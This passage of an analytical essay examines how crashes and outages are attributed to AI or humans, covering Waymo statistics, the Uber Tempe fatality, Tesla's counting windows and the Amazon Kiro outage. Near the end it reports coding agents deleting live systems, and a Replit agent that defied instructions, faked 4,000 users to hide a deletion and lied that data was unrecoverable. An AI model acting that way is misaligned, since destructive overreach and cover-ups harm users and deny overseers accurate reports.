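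Blame is easier to assign in single-vehicle crashes because no other driver is involved. In the IIHS study, Waymo had 85 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, based on four crashes. Jang found that they made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, which fits with the lower rate.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but a robotaxi often drives empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of those involving occupied cars.

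Jang estimated how much empty cars lower the share of driverless crashes that hurt someone, using crashes above a certain severity from all companies. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of these crashes, and in 44 per cent of those where the driverless car had someone inside. The figure for similar human crashes was 66 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the 38-point gap.

These percentages describe how often a crash injures someone, but Waymo's published result also depends on how often its cars crash. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those with someone inside the car, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82 to 72 per cent. This is only an approximation, because trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in speed and route.

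Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, who can be hurt even when its own car is empty. It also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. The airbag result is good evidence that empty cars do not explain most of Waymo's advantage.

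It is also debatable whether to correct for empty cars. Having nobody in the car is a real benefit when measuring how many people get hurt per mile of traffic, but it has nothing to do with how well the software drives. Teoh and colleagues add that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse the benefit. Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent to cancel its safety gains. This understates Waymo's case, because at its published injury rates, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased, unless the added traffic also made other drivers crash more.

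### Attentive drivers and newer cars

Waymo's human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that such an average measures how people actually drive, while a different baseline would measure how well a person could drive. They consider both comparisons legitimate.

For the second kind, Waymo developed a computer model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. Hawkins, a journalist, described tests in which Waymo's own software avoided crashes better than this virtual driver in the same simulated situations. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that the company has since built another model with the Delft University of Technology. Its virtual driver constantly simulates possible futures and chooses actions that lead to the safest and most predictable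 of them. Waymo expects it to be more accurate than the earlier version.

A simulation of this kind tests how well a driver gets out of a dangerous situation, but a crash rate also depends on how often the driver gets into one. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for NIEON drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Suppose such drivers covered 90 per cent of all miles and had 60 per cent of the crashes. The human rate in the IIHS study would fall from 4.06 to about 2.7, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68 to 53 per cent. These shares are invented, and no available data gives the real ones.

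Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results cannot be compared with a human success rate, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid, which makes the human score zero by design.

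Some critics object to the cars in the benchmark as well as the drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the results might look less impressive if Waymo compared its cars only with new ones that have modern safety features.

Insurance claims allow a partial comparison between Waymo and human drivers. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against each. An early study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims against Waymo, and no injury claims against it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a later study covering 25.3 million miles in four cities.

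| Human comparator | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of newer cars | 86% | 90% |

The table implies that drivers of the newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, had about 14 per cent fewer damage claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims than average. If their injury crash rate were also 20 per cent lower, a human benchmark limited to newer cars would be about 3.0 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 78 per cent instead of 82. Including older cars in the benchmark therefore seems to change Waymo's reduction only slightly.

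Claims data also avoid some of the underreporting in police files, because people who want money for repairs have a reason to file a claim even if they never called the police. But people file liability claims against someone they blame, so these studies come closer to measuring a fault-based rate than an involvement rate. People may also be more willing to claim against a large company than against another driver, which would make Waymo look worse. If Waymo settled small claims privately more often than ordinary drivers do, that would make it look better.

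Another objection is that Waymo should compare itself with professional drivers. The company replies that no public data cover taxi and ride-hail crashes across a wide range of outcomes, though some data do exist. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage filed with a California regulator to compare automated cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers, among others. It found that automated cars with a human safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles in the programme the paper examined, so the comparison is weak evidence about its current cars.

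### Data from the company itself

Almost everything known about Waymo's crashes starts with Waymo's own reports. The company says it is highly unlikely to have missed any crash with an injury or airbag deployment, and that NHTSA can investigate and take action if its reports look inconsistent. NHTSA has used such powers before: Teoh and colleagues cite its announcement of a consent order with Cruise, a rival robotaxi company that had left important facts out of its reports on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

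Waymo publishes the mileage and the list of crashes behind its results, so outsiders can check how it classified them. In 2024, after two outsiders contacted the company, it began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added four crashes to its earlier total. It also reclassified a crash in which a minibike rider fell off and the bike tumbled into a Waymo car. The original report had listed no injuries because the collision with the car had not hurt the rider. Waymo now counts it as an injury crash because it would have counted as one in the databases of human drivers' crashes.

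Waymo's crash record is least informative about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 0.02 fatal crashes per million miles, which works out to only about one over that distance. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately, and it groups them with serious-injury crashes.

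## The Uber test car in Tempe and other crashes under human supervision

Waymo's driverless cars have nobody at the wheel, so its researchers can count every crash against the same system. Many other automated vehicles carry a person whose job is to watch the road and take over in an emergency. When one of these vehicles crashes, someone has to decide whether to blame that person, the software or both.

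On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car with experimental self-driving software, which had been driving for 19 minutes with a safety driver behind the wheel.

### The last six seconds

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor data and from a camera facing the safety driver.

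| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "unknown object" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | "Unknown object" partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
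| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has steered | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough to stop but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept no lasting record of her moving steadily towards the car's path. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Uber had not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross, although the company trained its safety drivers to expect this.

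Uber had also limited what the software could do in an emergency. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g, the software did nothing for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms and relied on the safety driver to step in, but the car gave her no alert when that second began. If braking at the permitted limit could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, full braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 15 mph, allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond.

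The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving software was on, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

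The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. That estimate may be too long for somebody supervising software. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and by the NTSB's figures a driver had to begin full braking no later than about two seconds before impact to stop in time. A supervisor had to realise by then that the software was not going to react. Even so, a driver watching the road would probably have braked soon enough to make the collision much less severe.

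### One death under three rules

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

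By law, the NTSB does not assign fault. A researcher comparing people with machines must still decide how to classify the crash, and three plausible rules for assigning blame would each classify it differently.

| Convention | Question for the coder | Answer in Tempe | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last chance | Who could have stepped in at the end? | The safety driver | Human |
| Any contributing factor | Whose failures helped cause the crash? | The safety driver, the software, Uber's managers and others | Both |
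| Party in control | Who was driving? | The software | AI |

The last-chance rule produces this answer only because Uber had assigned the final task to the safety driver. The software could also have prevented the crash. When Uber reran the events with software from September 2018, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. A coder who considers only the people in the car will also miss that, taken literally, the last chance may have been Volvo's braking system, which would have activated 1.4 seconds before impact if Uber had left it on.

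Under the any-factor rule, whether the software counts as a factor depends on which part of the report the coder reads. The findings describe the software's inability to classify Herzberg or predict her path, but the statement of probable cause and contributing factors lists only failures by people and organisations. In their study of airline accidents, Wiegmann and Shappell coded only the causes that investigators had listed. A coder who did the same here would find no entry for the software.

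The result of the party-in-control rule depends on when the coder checks who had control, even though the rule seems the most straightforward. The safety driver's steering switched the software off 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was about a foot from Herzberg. A coder who checks at the moment of impact would therefore record the human as in control.

In testimony to a Senate committee, the NTSB said that the large majority of road deaths "can be directly linked to human error", and then discussed the Tempe crash. Under the last-chance rule, Herzberg's death would be another example of the human error that automated cars are supposed to eliminate.

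The same problem affects minor crashes. Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33, and passing pedestrians vandalised a stopped car in two. In one of the remaining two, the test car hit a bent bollard. In the other, the safety driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. An involvement rate would include at least 35 of these events. A count of crashes in which the software steered the car into something would include only the bollard crash, and a coder who strictly applied the last-chance rule could blame even that on the safety driver.

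### How many seconds before impact

People often take control just before a crash, so companies and regulators count a crash as automated if the system was on at any point within a set number of seconds before impact.

NHTSA's window for crash reports starts 30 seconds before a crash. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also treats a system as engaged if someone tried to switch it on in that window, even if the attempt failed. In response to comments on the rule, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) defends 30 seconds as long enough to cover the handover between software and driver and possible confusion about which is driving. It adds that changing the window could make trends harder to follow.

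Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the owner supervises. The company uses a five-second window for its published safety statistics. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, quotes Tesla's explanation that five seconds allows for the time drivers need "to recognize potential hazards and take manual control". Tesla used the same window in an older report on its Autopilot system and called it conservative.

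Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph when its software detects a stopped truck, sounds an alarm and hands over to the driver one second before impact. The car covers 95 feet in that second, and the driver has no time to react. In another case, the software loses track of the lane markings and hands over eight seconds before impact. The driver looks up from the radio, takes a few seconds to work out that the car is no longer steering itself, and hits a barrier.

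| Counting rule | Handover 1 second before | Handover 8 seconds before |
|---|---|---|
| System on at impact | Manual | Manual |
| System on within 5 seconds | Automated | Manual |
| System on within 30 seconds | Automated | Automated |

Under Tesla's five-second rule, a company could not remove a crash from its record by switching the software off one second before impact. The five-second and 30-second rules differ only when the software is switched off between five and 30 seconds before impact. Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, so Tesla's rule probably leaves out some crashes to which FSD contributed. This is plausible, but he does not estimate how many.

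The window can have a large effect because a crash that is no longer counted as automated may be counted as manual instead. Suppose a company's cars drive 50 million miles with the software on and 50 million with it off, and have 100 crashes in total. The software is on at impact in 20 of them. It went off less than five seconds before impact in another 10, and between five and 30 seconds before in 10 more.

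| Counting rule | Automated crashes | Manual crashes | Apparent reduction with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| On at impact | 20 | 80 | 75% |
| Within 5 seconds | 30 | 70 | 57% |
| Within 30 seconds | 40 | 60 | 33% |

A long window also includes crashes that had nothing to do with the software. A driver who turns the system off, drives for 25 seconds and then runs a red light has made an ordinary human error. Suppose drivers switch the system off once every five miles and then continue at 30 mph, covering a quarter of a mile in the next 30 seconds. If they crash as often per mile as the system does, these ordinary crashes would add only about 5 per cent to the automated count. The true figure could be higher, because drivers often take over where the road is difficult.

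NHTSA chose its 30-second window to find possible defects, and including a few irrelevant crashes does little harm for that purpose. The agency says its reporting programme is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. A company could publish its results for several windows to show whether its conclusion depends on the choice, since neither five nor 30 seconds is the correct window for measuring safety.

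### A safety record that belongs to two parties

Even with a perfect time window, crashes under supervision measure the software and the supervisor together. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, acknowledges this by attributing FSD's low collision rates partly to drivers' ability to take over. It also states that the driver "retains full responsibility" for supervising the road and intervening when necessary. Tesla is less careful in its marketing, where *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* tells customers that FSD "keeps you safer", with seven times fewer major collisions, and also that it does not replace them as the driver.

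Suppose some software makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million miles. Supervisors correct 98 of them, and the other two lead to crashes. People driving without the software crash four times per million miles. The supervised system has half the human crash rate, but without supervisors the software would crash 25 times as often as people. If the company also blames both crashes on inattentive supervisors, the software appears to have caused no crashes.

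Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is a reasonable way to study whether supervised software makes driving safer. Article 39 reports that major collisions were 40 to 69 per cent less frequent with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and Tesla could not adjust its fleet data for weather, traffic or time of day.

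Comparisons with the average American driver are weaker. According to Koopman, Tesla reported one major highway collision per 8.9 million miles with FSD, 5.9 times the US average distance of 1.5 million miles per collision. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one per 5 million miles, and FSD's distance is 1.8 times that. In March 2026, Tesla explained that its US average relies on a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Koopman objects that Tesla's own count depends mostly on whether airbags or similar devices deployed, so it leaves out some crashes with towed vehicles that the human baseline includes.

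Tesla also counts crashes in different ways. Its fleet figures include crashes regardless of blame, which Koopman calls good practice. For Tesla's European tests, however, Article 39 reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles. That figure would exclude a collision that Tesla attributed to another road user or to its own test driver.

### Blame and the nearest human

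The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the habit of blaming the supervisor in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it, although the operator may have had little control over what happened.

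One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation they had rarely practised. Public accounts focused on their mistakes. Elish does not deny that operators make errors in such cases, but she argues that responsibility stays with the nearest human even after control has moved to a machine. Amazon raised the same question of responsibility outside transport when it described an outage involving its coding agent as "user error".

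The Tempe investigation only partly supports Elish's account. The NTSB listed the safety driver first among the causes, and it had also cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes of partly automated cars, in Williston, Florida, and Culver City, California. But it did not protect Uber, since many of its 19 findings concern the company's decisions, and it addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, regulators and an association of state vehicle agencies. The legal outcome fits Elish's account better. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

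Experiments show a similar tendency in ordinary people, though only under certain conditions. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to read invented cases in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first. The researchers varied which driver was a human, which was a machine, and which made a mistake. Participants then judged how much blame each driver deserved.

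When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine, which counts against the idea that people always blame the human. When the two shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. This matches the Tempe crash, where the software failed to recognise Herzberg and the safety driver failed to watch the road.

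The participants were members of the public judging short stories, so the experiment does not show that trained investigators do the same. It also measured blame, and a coder can record a software failure as a cause without blaming anyone for it. But if coders share this tendency, they will attribute too little to the software most often in crashes where both the human and the software fail. Such crashes are probably common under supervision, because an attentive supervisor prevents many of the software's mistakes from causing crashes.

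### Holding a supervisor accountable

There is a good case for holding the Tempe safety driver accountable. She was paid mainly to watch the road. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks and prohibited phone use, and she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that she knew the rule about phones. If supervisors could always blame the software, they would have less reason to pay attention, and a safety system that depends on them would become more dangerous.

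The case against putting all the responsibility on her is also strong. The NTSB concluded from decades of research that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Her 73 trips may therefore have made her less watchful. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single drivers about five months before the crash, which increased her workload and removed a colleague who might have objected to the phone. It filmed its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so managers knew this happened.

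More than one of these arguments can be right. A court can find that a driver neglected her duty and that her employer also neglected its own. Landsberg himself blamed the driver, Uber, the regulator and Herzberg.

For measurement, the answer is different because the purpose is to predict what will happen when people use the system again. If a company puts 1,000 supervised cars on the road, some supervisors will look at their phones. The resulting crashes belong in the supervised system's crash rate, even if the supervisors deserve punishment. A researcher who counts them as human error instead makes the system look safer than it will be.

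The human baseline for such a system should therefore come from people driving without it, and should exclude crashes that occurred while people were supervising it. If the company removes the supervisors, it needs a new estimate of the system's crash rate, because the old rate leaves out the crashes they prevented. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used two people per car, a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and a top speed of 25 mph. A lower crash rate after that would not by itself have shown that the software had improved, because closer supervision and lower speeds could also have reduced crashes.

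## The Amazon outage involving the Kiro coding agent

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup the system ran in, and customers lost access for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI.

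The table compares the newspaper's account with Amazon's. The newspaper's account is drawn from The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, and Amazon's from its published reply and its statements to reporters.

| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | A system used by customers, for 13 hours | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, "brief[ly]" and in one region |
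| Kiro's part | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | A "coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervening | Misconfigured access controls |
| Second approval | Engineers did not need one, though they normally would | Became mandatory afterwards |
| Other outages | At least one more, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

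Both sides accept that an AI tool was involved and that Amazon tightened its rules afterwards. They disagree about whether the agent's decision was a cause.

They also disagree about how many incidents there were. Amazon first said the second one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event disrupted only internal systems. A count limited to outages that customers notice would then leave it out, even if an agent had made the same kind of mistake.

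### Permissions and the missing second approval

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. Amazon said somebody had misconfigured a role, which gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of their operator and gave them the same permissions. Kiro could therefore delete anything the engineer could.

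Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, unless the user changes that setting. The engineer may have turned these requests off, approved the deletion without understanding it, or never received a request because of a fault in Kiro. Amazon did not say in its statement which of these happened. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the first possibility best.

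After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder's argument that this timing fits poorly with Amazon's explanation is weak, because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's. But the new rule suggests that the problem went beyond one careless user. Somebody set up the role, somebody ran Kiro, and managers allowed both without a second check. These may have been different people, and the term "user error" doesn't distinguish between them.

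Amazon does not always blame people for outages. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the company attributed a more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software. Treating the two outages differently is reasonable, since a bug makes software do something its designers did not intend, whereas Kiro had permission to delete the environment. But if this convention were applied generally, agents could almost never be blamed, because every terrible decision by an agent with broad permissions would count as an access control problem.

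### System, contextual and cognitive causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to investigate such cases without choosing a single cause. It draws partly on HFACS, the aviation scheme with four levels of failure, and sorts the factors behind an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the job, such as an unclear request or a tool with too much access. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

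The table applies this framework to the December outage. The possible causes are hypotheses, except for the excessive permissions, which Amazon has confirmed.

| Kind of cause | Possible cause in December | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Kiro's standing instructions or training favoured rebuilding over repair, or the software failed to request approval | System prompt, change logs, logs from the software around the model |
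| Contextual | The role allowed too much, or the engineer's request was vague | Permissions and credentials, Kiro's settings, the engineer's request |
| Cognitive | Kiro overlooked that the environment was live, or did not consider a smaller repair | Reasoning trace, list of actions, the information Kiro had received |

Amazon blamed excessive tool access, which Ezell and colleagues list as a contextual factor. That explanation doesn't rule out a cognitive error by the agent, because in their framework cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of harm but arise from system and contextual factors. Broad permissions made the deletion possible, and a poor decision by the agent could have caused it.

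A reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer, could show whether Kiro had considered the effect on customers. But Ezell and colleagues caution that such text does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. Investigators would therefore need to compare the trace with what Kiro did and, if possible, rerun the same version of the agent in a copy of the environment.

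The framework's published list of factors has no entry for a missing second reviewer or for pressure from managers to use an agent. Both could count as contextual factors, and Ezell and colleagues say their list is incomplete. However, an investigator who looked only for the listed factors might miss the organisational causes that HFACS was designed to capture.

Amazon develops Kiro and runs the service that failed, so it is best placed to hold these records. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to share such findings. Logs may also be deleted; Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days. A company with a similar policy would have lost its mid-December logs before the Financial Times published its story, unless someone had saved them for an investigation.

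### No evidence of more mistakes

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Two outages cannot refute this, because the number of incidents involving agents also depends on how many changes agents make. According to Engadget, Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Agents that made 60 per cent of all changes would be involved in about 60 per cent of incidents even if they were as reliable as engineers working alone.

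Amazon's other argument, that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action, doesn't support the claim either. Suppose engineers handle 10,000 repairs and agents handle another 10,000, all with permissions that are too broad. The engineers delete a live environment twice and the agents do so 20 times. Amazon could truthfully blame access controls for all 22 deletions, because narrower permissions would have prevented them, even though the agents made the mistake ten times as often.

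To test its claim, Amazon would need to know how many changes were made by agents, by engineers with an agent's help, and by engineers alone. It would have to compare changes of similar difficulty and risk, made with similar permissions, and count the incidents involving each group before anyone decided whom to blame.

It would also need a lot of changes, because outages are rare. Suppose engineers cause one outage per 10,000 changes and agents cause two. Over 20,000 changes, agents would cause four outages on average and engineers would cause two. But even if agents were no worse than engineers, they would cause four or more about 14 per cent of the time by chance. Over 200,000 changes, the averages would be 40 and 20, a gap that chance would almost never produce. A company that has looked at too few changes could easily miss a twofold difference.

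A few weeks later, some evidence against Amazon's claim emerged from its online shopping business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried a Financial Times report on an internal briefing note. The note described a "trend of incidents" with features including "Gen-AI assisted changes", and listed new uses of generative AI without established safeguards as a contributing factor. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents had involved AI and that AI had not caused it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that somebody had deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting.

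The briefing note shows that people inside Amazon suspected a link, but it contains no error rate. Nolan also cites two comparisons from outside the company. CodeRabbit, a code review firm, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. Apiiro, a security firm, found that developers who used AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues. Both firms have a commercial interest in such results, and both studies predate the models that engineers use now. A reviewer may also catch an issue in a proposed change before it causes an outage. These comparisons are a reason to collect better data, but they don't prove that agents cause more outages.

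### Why recoding moves the ratio twice

Classifying an agent's incident as user error can change both the agent and human error rates in a comparison. Suppose agents and engineers each make 100,000 changes to live systems. The agents have 10 incidents and the engineers have 20, so the ratio of agent to human incidents is 0.5. A reviewer then attributes five of the agents' incidents to the people using them.

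| Treatment of the five incidents | Agent incidents | Human incidents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged to agents | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Left out of both counts | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Charged to people | 5 | 25 | 0.20 |

The agents now appear to have one-fifth of the human incident rate instead of half, although the total is still 30 incidents and nobody's behaviour has changed. In general:

reported ratio = (agent incidents − recoded incidents) ÷ (human incidents + recoded incidents)

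The share charged to agents falls from 1 to 0.5, and the share charged to people rises from 1 to 1.25. The distortion factor is therefore 0.5 divided by 1.25, or 0.4, which lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.2.

The five extra human incidents also happened during the agents' 100,000 changes, so they don't belong in a baseline for engineers working alone, just as crashes under supervision don't belong in a baseline for ordinary drivers.

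When the two rates are close, recoding a few incidents can reverse the result. If agents had 16 incidents and engineers 14, the ratio would be 1.14, and agents would look slightly worse. Reassigning two incidents from agents to engineers would change the counts to 14 and 16, lowering the ratio to 0.88 and making agents look slightly better.

### Two deleted databases

Two deletions by other coding agents show why a willingness to accept blame is a poor guide to classifying an incident. In 2025 an investor spent several days building a business application with an agent from Replit, a software company. He set limits on what it could do and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) reports that on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives, invented 4,000 users to hide the damage and wrongly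 told the investor that he could not recover the data.

In the 2026 case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because he had made a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

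Grigorev accepted the blame for his case, but Huang names nobody who accepted it for the Replit deletion. Someone who classified incidents by such admissions would record the Grigorev case as human error and could record the Replit case as AI error. This is partly reasonable, since the Replit agent broke explicit instructions and then gave false information about it, while Claude Code was working from a faulty setup in Grigorev's case. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, there is stronger evidence of a cognitive error in the Replit case and of a contextual factor in Grigorev's.

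But an involvement rate should include both deletions, because an agent carried out each one. If a user's apology removed an incident from the agent's record, agents with conscientious users would look safer than agents whose users complained.

Huang thinks asking who gave the agent too much authority is the wrong question. People authorise a task, the software checks individual operations, and the harm comes from the operations combined. A user might approve 47 separate steps without approving their overall result. This is a good reason not to treat an approval log as proof that a person chose the outcome. But an engineer who switches off all approval requests has made a decision that affects the risk, and an investigator should record it alongside the agent's actions.

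### The November 2026 outages

People can also blame AI too readily. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and messaging services failed. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States, and on 16 November customers of JPMorgan Chase had trouble using their accounts. That evening Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI." SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

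A technology industry contact, whom Mullin would not name, suggested to him that programs that write and repair their own code could overwhelm slower systems. In the same interview, Mullin called the incidents "all individually unrelated". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*, compared the theory with explanations from the organisations, none of which blamed AI. The FAA said that a flood of data had destabilised old air traffic control equipment. Microsoft cited a bug introduced in July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and Chase cited a software bug.

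Two days after the interview, a different link to AI emerged. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, relayed a Washington Sun report based on three people familiar with private talks in Congress. Bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), whose classified network had also failed, had told lawmakers that rushed security patches caused the outages. AI models had found flaws in their software, and the organisations hurried to fix them before attackers with similar models could exploit them. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier.

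The evidence for this explanation is stronger for the banks and the NSA than for the other outages. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to both. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, later said on the record that AI-related security patching was behind recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). But nobody has shown that patches for AI-found flaws caused the Microsoft or FAA failures. Liz Fong-Jones, a software reliability specialist, told Axios that the outages were cascading failures of a decades-old kind and had nothing to do with AI-written code.

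Whether outages seem unusually frequent depends on whether one counts problem reports or major outages. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website that tracks outages, received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But there were only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. Any claim that AI caused a rise in outages would have to account for this lower monthly count.

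If the patching account is right, the AI models found real flaws, as their users wanted, and people then decided how quickly to install the fixes and how much to test them. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, reported the same account under a headline stating that AI had "caused" the outages, though the article explained the role of the updates. AI was a factor in that the patching might not have been urgent without it, but that is different from an agent making an error. An outage of this kind would belong in an agent's incident count only if the agent had written or installed the faulty patch.

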